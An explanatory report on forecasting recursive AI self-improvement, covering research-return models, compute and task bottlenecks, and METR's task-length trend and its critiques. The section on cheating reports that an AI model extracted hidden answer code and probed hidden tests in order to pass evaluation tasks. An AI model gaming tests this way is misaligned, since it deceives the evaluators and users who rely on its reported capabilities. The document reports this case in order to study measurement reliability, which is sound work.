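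A smaller λ − β delays the acceleration and requires far more total improvement before the pace increases tenfold. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve beyond computational and physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are, but software is more likely to reach one before a 100,000-fold improvement than before a 370-fold one.

We can't date the acceleration from r alone. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72, r is still 1.39, but λ − β is 0.28 and the pace increases tenfold after 23 months instead of 17. Steady past growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so it can't distinguish between these cases. The average λ of 1.40 is also above the maximum of 1 in Jones's theory, which suggests that the estimates include something besides the effect of extra researchers.

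The calculation assumes that software improves at today's pace when full automation begins. But Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could then do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that the computers can produce in a day by the 500,000 tokens an AI system uses for a day's research. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. Such a jump in E would make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months, unless something other than labour held research back.

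### Returns measured on human researchers

The calculation uses estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 by studying the history of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two include values at which progress would slow down. If β stays at 1.01, an r of 1.2 gives the 31 months in the table, and 1.9 gives about 9 months. An earlier study of computer chess estimated r at 0.83.

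Li and colleagues illustrate how much this uncertainty matters, though they don't present their numbers as a forecast. They chose a probability distribution for r to match the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives r a 74 percent chance of being above 1. If it is, the model's progress becomes infinite after a median of 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance that this takes more than five years and a 7 percent chance that it takes more than ten. The long delays come from values of r only just above 1.

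The data behind r are indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. This count leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. If their number grew at a different rate from the number inside the field, the estimate of r is wrong.

Computing power was also growing quickly during the years they studied, and some software improvements help only on large computers. A group led by Hans Gundlach measured this effect by retraining old AI models with and without particular innovations. The group accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6. With computing power held fixed, as it is in the 17-month calculation, similar innovations might help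 much less, so r could be lower than the historical estimates.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most cover the initial training of a model but leave out later training and improvements to the software that lets the model use tools. Chan and colleagues also point out that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, counting AI systems understates how much they add to research as they become more capable.

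Even a perfect estimate of r for the past would describe only human researchers. Lucas's argument applies because full automation would change who does the research and how they organise it. Copies of one AI system might all try the same idea, which would lower λ, or they might coordinate better than people do. The amount of labour would also be far outside the tested range. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, whereas the model would be used to predict the effects of labour thousands of times larger. According to Chan and colleagues, the record of such models in economics covers growth of only a few percent a year.

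### Experiments need computers

The 17-month calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Whether this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Economists often write research output as

[½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is labour and C is computing power for experiments. Suppose both start at 1, and automation multiplies labour by a million while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about 250,000-fold. As σ approaches 1, the increase approaches 1,000-fold. If σ is 0.5, output only doubles, and no further increase in labour can raise it beyond that.

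*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Its two versions of the model give opposite answers. In one, labour substitutes well for computing power, so an explosion remains possible. The other assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, so the same computers can run fewer experiments as models get bigger. In that version, labour can hardly replace computing power.

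More efficient software does not by itself remove the second result. It reduces the compute needed for experiments, but also for training the largest models, so experiments still have to keep up as those models grow. Being able to learn from small experiments would help. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. But small experiments may reveal little about which ideas work at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

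A forecaster should report both answers, as when two formulas fit the same bond prices. The 17-month figure comes only from the version of the model that assumes computing power does not limit research. An AI company could narrow the gap between the two answers by testing whether ideas that work in small experiments also work in large ones.

### Tasks that only people can do

Making E proportional to A also assumes that AI can do every task in AI research. If it can't, the remaining tasks may hold up the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives how far. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and let σ now measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. However many AI researchers there are, research output can't exceed

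L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is what the human researchers would produce on their own. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 4 times the human output. At 90 percent it is 100 times, and at 99 percent it is 10,000 times. The ceiling rises because people can concentrate on the tasks that are left.

The choice of σ can settle the result in advance. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* calculates that only 13 percent automation is enough for fully explosive growth, but notes that its formula is equivalent to setting σ to 1. With that formula, tasks that only people can do never impose a ceiling. The article considers such bottlenecks important, but argues that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Economists have little data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, so this argument shows that explosive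 growth is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, had already modelled AI taking over tasks gradually. It measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. According to Tadepalli, Davidson and others who built similar models chose σ partly from estimates of how easily whole economies substitute machines for workers. Those estimates come from existing industries, so applying them to AI research is an extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu instead used data from AI companies, but they measured substitution between labour and computing power, not between tasks.

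Davidson's later models changed other assumptions. Two from 2025, one written with Daniel Eth and the other with Tom Houlden, assumed from the start that AI research was fully automated. This made the value of r the main question, but the models left out the transition to full automation. Tadepalli objects that full automation is hard to observe in advance, whereas forecasters can measure the speed of automation now. He also objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. A 2026 model by Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek returned to gradual automation and added feedback between AI and the rest of the economy.

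### Quality and quantity in one number

The letter A has to stand for two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* improvements let the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do, while *capability* improvements let AI do work that it couldn't do before. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford.

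Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability and finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of computers over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

Tadepalli then estimates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. Efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.92 a year and research labour at about 0.86, so the return on efficiency is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or about 1.07. The return on capability is 3.45, which he calculates by converting the growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete into a share of research work, using an assumption about how many long tasks research contains.

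The margin on efficiency is very small. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten or more.

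Most earlier estimates of r may also have measured the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Tadepalli gives most weight to an estimate based on falling prices for running models of fixed ability, but it covers only about a year and a half and a small set of models. His model leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether the shortage of computing power that Whitfill and Wu studied would prevent an explosion.

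Ord instead concludes from the distinction that the usual model is something of a lower bound. He calls it a "labour explosion" because its AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, whereas real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. His conclusion seems reasonable once AI can do everything a human researcher can. Before then, Tadepalli's bottleneck applies, because extra copies of a system can't do tasks it can't yet do.

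Measuring intelligence directly is also difficult because the choice of scale can change the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so forecasters who claim that AI progress is accelerating need to say which scale they are using.

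### The time a training run takes

Jones's equation is continuous, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI company may have to train a new model first, and training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, after about eight months, software doubles in less time than a long training run takes. The third doubling takes only 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days.

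Companies can make some improvements without training a new model, by training an existing one further or making it cheaper to run. Better methods also reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so training runs could become shorter. Chan and colleagues mention these possibilities but say it is unclear how far they can go. The last nine months of the forecast therefore depend on an untested assumption about training.

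Li and colleagues calculated what happens if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce. Any such delay, however short, prevents progress from becoming infinite at a finite date, whatever the value of r. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings completed so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

Ord's analysis is more general. He calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the *generation time*. If this time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of loops can fit into any finite period. Each loop adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however large those improvements are. Progress can become infinite by some date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many loops to fit before that date.

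In a 1985 example, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who speed up as their computers do. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so all the doublings fit within four years. Real chip factories could not keep halving the time they need, so the sequence would stop well before then.

Ord thinks a different path is more plausible. AI progress would accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate once the generation time reaches its minimum, and eventually level off. On this path, an accelerating curve fitted to the early years would describe them well but overestimate later progress.

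### Where the model must fail

With a λ − β of 0.39, the doubling times add up to 19 months even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

The model therefore predicts infinitely good software 19 months after full automation. Chan and colleagues treat this as impossible, because some problems have to be solved in order and computers can run only so fast. So the model leaves out whatever would stop the growth, and its predictions must become wrong before the 19 months are over.

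The model can still be useful for earlier dates. Ord compares it to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well even though nothing grows exponentially for ever. The population curve was roughly right for more than thirty years after 1960, although it led to an impossible date. The forecast's reliability depends on how close it is to the point where the model fails, and here it is very close. In the model, the pace becomes tenfold at about 17 months, only two months before software becomes infinitely good, and the limits on training time could apply much earlier.

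The infinite date also comes partly from the mathematical form that economists chose. In Jones's equation with AI labour, any growth that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations can produce growth faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. One example is

dA/dt = A × log A

which could describe researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows. Measurements over a limited period may not distinguish this form from Jones's. But a forecaster who only needs to know whether AI progress will be dangerously fast may not need to choose between them. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would already bring a decade of progress every year.

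### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems already do part of AI research, so a forecaster can look for the feedback before full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, defines *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that the growth rate of technology rises with its level, A, while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. This requires a 1 percent improvement in A to raise the speed of progress, dA/dt, by more than 1 percent.

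Without AI labour, Jones's equation falls short of this, because a 1 percent improvement in A raises dA/dt by only (1 − β) percent. AI labour adds to that. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in A raises total effective research labour by s percent. The condition for acceleration is then

1 − β + λ × s > 1

or s > β/λ. With the average estimates that Chan and colleagues use, s has to be above 0.72. Under full automation s is 1, and while people do all the research it is 0.

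Citing Cunningham and his co-authors, Chan and colleagues report that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the economists explain in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that they study the feedback to forecast capabilities, and in particular whether the rapid progress of the past five years will accelerate.

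The statistics AI companies publish don't measure s. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI reports that its AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by the middle of August. These numbers show that companies use AI much more than they did. But an agent can run for three days without adding three days of useful research, and some of its work may be on tasks that weren't limiting the pace of research. To estimate s, an economist would also need to know how much faster research goes when the AI systems improve.

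### Telling acceleration from steady growth

If an explosion began, the data would at first look much like ordinary progress. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell the two apart, under conditions that favour the observer. In their version of the model, progress consists of separate improvements that arrive at random times. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the initial rate and how much faster improvements would arrive in an explosion.

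The table shows how many improvements the observer needs to see to have at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. It uses a λ − β of 0.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. The last column is the average time left before the model's progress becomes infinite.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the observer can decide | Average months left |
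|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Small improvements are easier to learn from because they arrive more often, so the random gaps between them average out sooner. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs 17.3 months on average to decide, and by then the pace is more than ten times faster.

Real observers are worse off because they see published papers, new models and company statistics, and have to guess which represent real improvements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, and withdrew three a day later after someone found a sign error. Observers also don't know the initial rate. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that this alone would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. Someone who repeats the test after each improvement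 needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, as with the cumulative-sum test.

The delay matters most for responses that take time to prepare. Suppose progress comes in doublings, and a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing before the model's infinite date, it must start while the next doubling is still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the calculation, the first doubling after full automation is expected to take only 4.5 months, so on these assumptions a government that started on the first day of full automation would be too late to have that chance.

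Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will continue to accelerate, unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would show that progress had accelerated, but not that it was heading for infinity. He would still count strong returns as evidence for an explosion, and suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for training, so that forecasters can directly check the assumption that the loop can keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, because economists need those numbers to estimate r.

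## Checking trend curves of AI task length

A forecaster who can't estimate the returns to research can still plot a measure of AI ability against time and extend the line. The best-known chart of this kind, from METR, shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It requires no theory of what causes progress, but for the same reason it can't show when progress will speed up or stall.

### From task times to a doubling time

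METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns them into a single number. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. If there is no reliable time for a task, METR uses an estimate. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

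p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs to complete it, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent *time horizon*. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated an h of about 12 hours, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. On this curve, Opus 4.6 completes about 60 percent of 6-hour tasks and 40 percent of 24-hour tasks.

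The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a system can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors corrected the misreading of the horizon as unattended working time and warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the *doubling time*, D. A forecaster who extends the line from a horizon of h expects it to reach a target after

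D × log₂(target / h)

Extrapolating METR's trend in AI task length assumes that the length will keep growing at the same rate and that the human completion times are accurate. It also assumes that METR's tasks represent the work being forecast and that a 50 percent success rate is good enough for that work.

### How far away is a working month?

A forecaster might want to know when AI systems will complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. That is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. One table by METR (2026) gives three doubling times: 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 for models since 2023, and 88.6 for models since 2024. If the count starts at the release of Opus 4.6, the forecast is early 2027 with the shortest doubling time, mid-2027 with the middle one, and early 2028 with the longest.

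The table below shows how the forecast changes with the starting horizon. The starting horizons of 5 and 66 hours are the ends of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Starting horizon for Opus 4.6 | Days at a doubling time of 88.6 | Days at 130.8 | Days at 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 337 | 497 | 747 |
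| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | 448 | 662 | 995 |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | 119 | 175 | 263 |
| 7 hours 11 minutes (private tasks only) | 402 | 594 | 892 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes (80 percent success) | 634 | 937 | 1,407 |

The shortest doubling time is the most recent, but it is estimated from the fewest models. A forecaster who picks 2024 as the break point because the chart seems to bend there will also find a break too easily, as happens with Chow's test when the break date is chosen by looking at the data.

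The bend could also come partly from the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, while o1, released that December, reached about 40. The 88.6-day figure is therefore based partly on models that crossed this easy stretch, which is not part of the range from 12 hours to 167.

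The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though both calculations used mostly the same models. With a doubling time of 165 days, tasks that take a working month would be 628 days away instead of 497.

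Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task took a person half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction and move the forecast by 106 to 236 days, depending on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short relative to the others, and the true doubling time is different.

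### METR's test of its own curve

Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the data barely constrained the upper end of its estimated time horizon. In March, METR (2026) examined how much the estimate depended on its modelling choices. It had just fixed a mistake in the fitting procedure, and the fix lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to results on easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50 percent success at a longer task length. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its success rate had risen.

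Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system was the most accurate, but several others, including the original, did about equally well, so this test can't show which horizon is right. The test also covers only METR's tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours, while a working month is more than five times as long.

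A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, the horizon changed by about 10 percent or less. Nearly all of the drop for Opus 4.6 came from four machine-learning tasks on which it had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at tasks of that type.

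The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. By its analysis, about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones are disproportionately overestimates, so the horizons estimated for the best models are probably too high.

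METR estimated how much noise in its task lengths inflated the time horizon by adding more noise, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the horizon for Opus 4.6 should be 25 to 40 percent lower, though METR warned that the method extrapolates beyond the data. With this correction and only private tasks, the logistic curve gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, near the bottom of the original interval. ErnestScribbler found an error that instead made horizons too short, because METR's times leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

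METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Cheating at the edge of the suite

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, which showed how unreliable the measurements could be. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

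METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways, with these results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Days to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 344 to 763 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 109 to 242 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

The last column applies the shortest and longest doubling times to the central estimate. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

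How to score attempts in which a model cheated depends on what is being forecast. A faked solution is useless to an employer who needs working software, so failure is the right score for a forecast of practical usefulness. There is less reason to score the attempt as a failure when forecasting capability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

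In November 2026 METR released a longer suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones and some require judgement. Certain abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

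### Benchmark tasks and real work

A program can check the answers to most of METR's original tasks. Such tasks are also the easiest to train AI systems on, because an automatic check can supply the reward. If models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, the trend line overstates their progress on other work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different time horizons, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

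OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at their own employees' tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these figures that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

To compare these numbers with METR's line, Naam used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, the 80 percent horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Horizons extrapolated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

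Part of this gap comes from the definition of task length. METR's human testers are new to each task, and someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Some of the rest may come from the rule of thumb, which extends a relationship to models on which no one has measured it.

If horizons in real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would stay constant and only delay the forecast by 447 to 991 days. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short record, and employees may have given AI harder tasks as they came to trust it more. Even so, these are observations of the target work itself, which METR's suite can only approximate.

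### A constant rate of failure

A 50 percent success rate may suit a user who can check results cheaply and try again, while a user who can't needs to know the horizon at 80 or 99 percent. METR calculates these from the logistic curve, but in 2025 Ord proposed a different form. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

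p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is again the time a person needs, and h is the 50 percent horizon, which becomes a half-life. An agent that completes half of 1-hour tasks should complete a quarter of 2-hour tasks and an eighth of 3-hour tasks. The reasoning is that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that fails any step fails the whole task. Ord's equation has no β, so h determines the horizon at every success rate. The 80 percent horizon is always about a third of h, and the 99 percent horizon about one-seventieth.

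A constant failure rate and METR's curve share the same h, so the choice between them barely affects a forecast of the 50 percent horizon. At higher success rates, they differ more. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies an 80 percent horizon of nearly 4 hours, while METR's curve implies 1 hour 10 minutes. At 99 percent, the horizons are about 10 minutes and about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

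METR's March analysis allows a test of Ord's assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. One of the curves METR fitted, which Gus Hamilton had earlier fitted to the same data, was a *Weibull* survival curve. Its shape parameter, k, determines how the risk changes as a task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls if k is below 1. METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5, or 0.66 after correcting for noise in the task lengths. Both values are well below 1, so Opus 4.6 failed long tasks less often than a constant rate calibrated on short ones would predict.

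An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would produce this pattern, and so would a mixture of tasks with different failure rates. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It completes about 75 percent of all 1-hour tasks and 47 percent of all 10-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that matched the first number would put the second below 6 percent. The risk of failure per hour appears to fall with task length, even though it is constant for each kind of task, because nearly all the successes at 10 hours come from the kind the agent is good at.

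METR's results for GPT-5 support the second explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If it had one constant failure rate for all tasks, then with six attempts at each it should have succeeded every time on at most 7 percent of them and failed every time on at most 5 percent. Its success therefore depends heavily on the task. An employer who wants 99 percent reliability may do better by finding out which tasks a system can always do than by giving it shorter ones.

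### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic worked on its timeline model, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

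In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous critic, attacked the model at length, objecting mainly to this faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take only 36 more, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting point then has little influence on the forecast, as the table shows for a target of 167 hours.

| Horizon at the start | Months if every doubling takes 4 months | Months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
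|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 | 25 |
| 15 seconds | 61 | 32 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 181 | 40 |

On the curve, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which could do nothing useful, reaches a horizon of one working month only 15 months later than a system that starts at 15 minutes. The measured horizon, the model's main evidence, therefore hardly affects the result once someone has chosen the curve. titotal also argued that the curve had little empirical support and that the simulation's code did not always match its written description.

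Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth as plausible. A system that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Longer tasks may also require fewer new skills at each doubling, since someone who can manage a two-month project can probably manage a four-month one. These are reasons to expect the doublings to shorten eventually, but they don't show that the shortening has begun or that 10 percent is the right amount.

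METR's data give only weak evidence about whether each doubling takes less time than the last. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the result is a hyperbola with an exponent of about 6.6, compared with 0.99 in the population curve of 1960. It bends much less sharply than that curve, so it is harder to tell from an exponential. The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 fit such a hyperbola, but they also fit a single speed-up followed by steady growth.

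The dispute matters more for longer target tasks. If both curves start at 12 hours with a first doubling time of 88.6 days, they reach tasks of one working month after 292 and 337 days, a gap of 45 days. For tasks of ten working years, the gap is nearly a year.

Around the end of 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced the model. With the new one, they forecast fully automated coding about three years later than before, mainly because they now expected partial automation to speed up research less. According to Naam, in their most recent updates they again project a singularity fairly soon.

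Observers disagree about how accurate the original scenario has been. Naam finds that by late 2026 it had overestimated the length of tasks that AI can do in real work by more than 100 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of it. They differ largely because they compare different quantities. Naam compares task length, for which the scenario used METR's definition, with real work expected to be harder. thezvi considers how much AI speeds up AI research, for which the evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic in November 2026.

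The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores at Anthropic rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of it.

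If horizons elsewhere grew faster by the same factor of 1.9, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to 69, and they would reach a working month 262 days after the release of Opus 4.6 instead of 497. But the factor comes from one company, which according to Naam was partly catching up with its rivals. Applying it to task length also assumes that the old relationship between benchmark scores and horizons still holds, and OpenAI's figures on real work give reason to doubt that.

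## Deciding what use to make of the model

The checks rarely produce a clear pass or failure. METR's trend line, for example, fits the past well but is far above the figures from real work. The forecaster still has to decide how to use the line's prediction, and has options besides accepting or rejecting it.

### What the findings support

The table matches the main findings with the uses they support. All the examples are cases from earlier sections.

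| Finding | Use of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The new conditions are inside the tested range, and the intervals held up in rehearsal | Use the forecast as it stands | Tomorrow's temperature |
| The model passed in part of the range | Use it only there | Heatwaves several days ahead |
| The errors have a known cause | Change the model and test it again | Friction in O'Hagan's machine |
| A load-bearing assumption may fail | Widen the interval | Global temperature in 2100 |
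| Other models or people have information that this model lacks | Combine them | Flu searches with the CDC's delayed figures |
| Nobody can say whether the main assumption will hold | Explore what would follow if it did | The two Ebola scenarios |
| The model does worse than a simple benchmark | Drop it | Google Flu Trends on its own |

Restricting a model works only if someone notices when conditions leave the permitted range. Thompson and Smith describe real-time forecasting systems that show a "purple light" to tell users not to read the output in the usual way. A system can show the light when the model enters a region it has never been in before, or when its outputs look abnormal.

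A changed model is a new model with no track record. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It asked American banks to run the old and new versions of a model side by side and compare both versions' forecasts with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, it needed more work before it replaced the old one.

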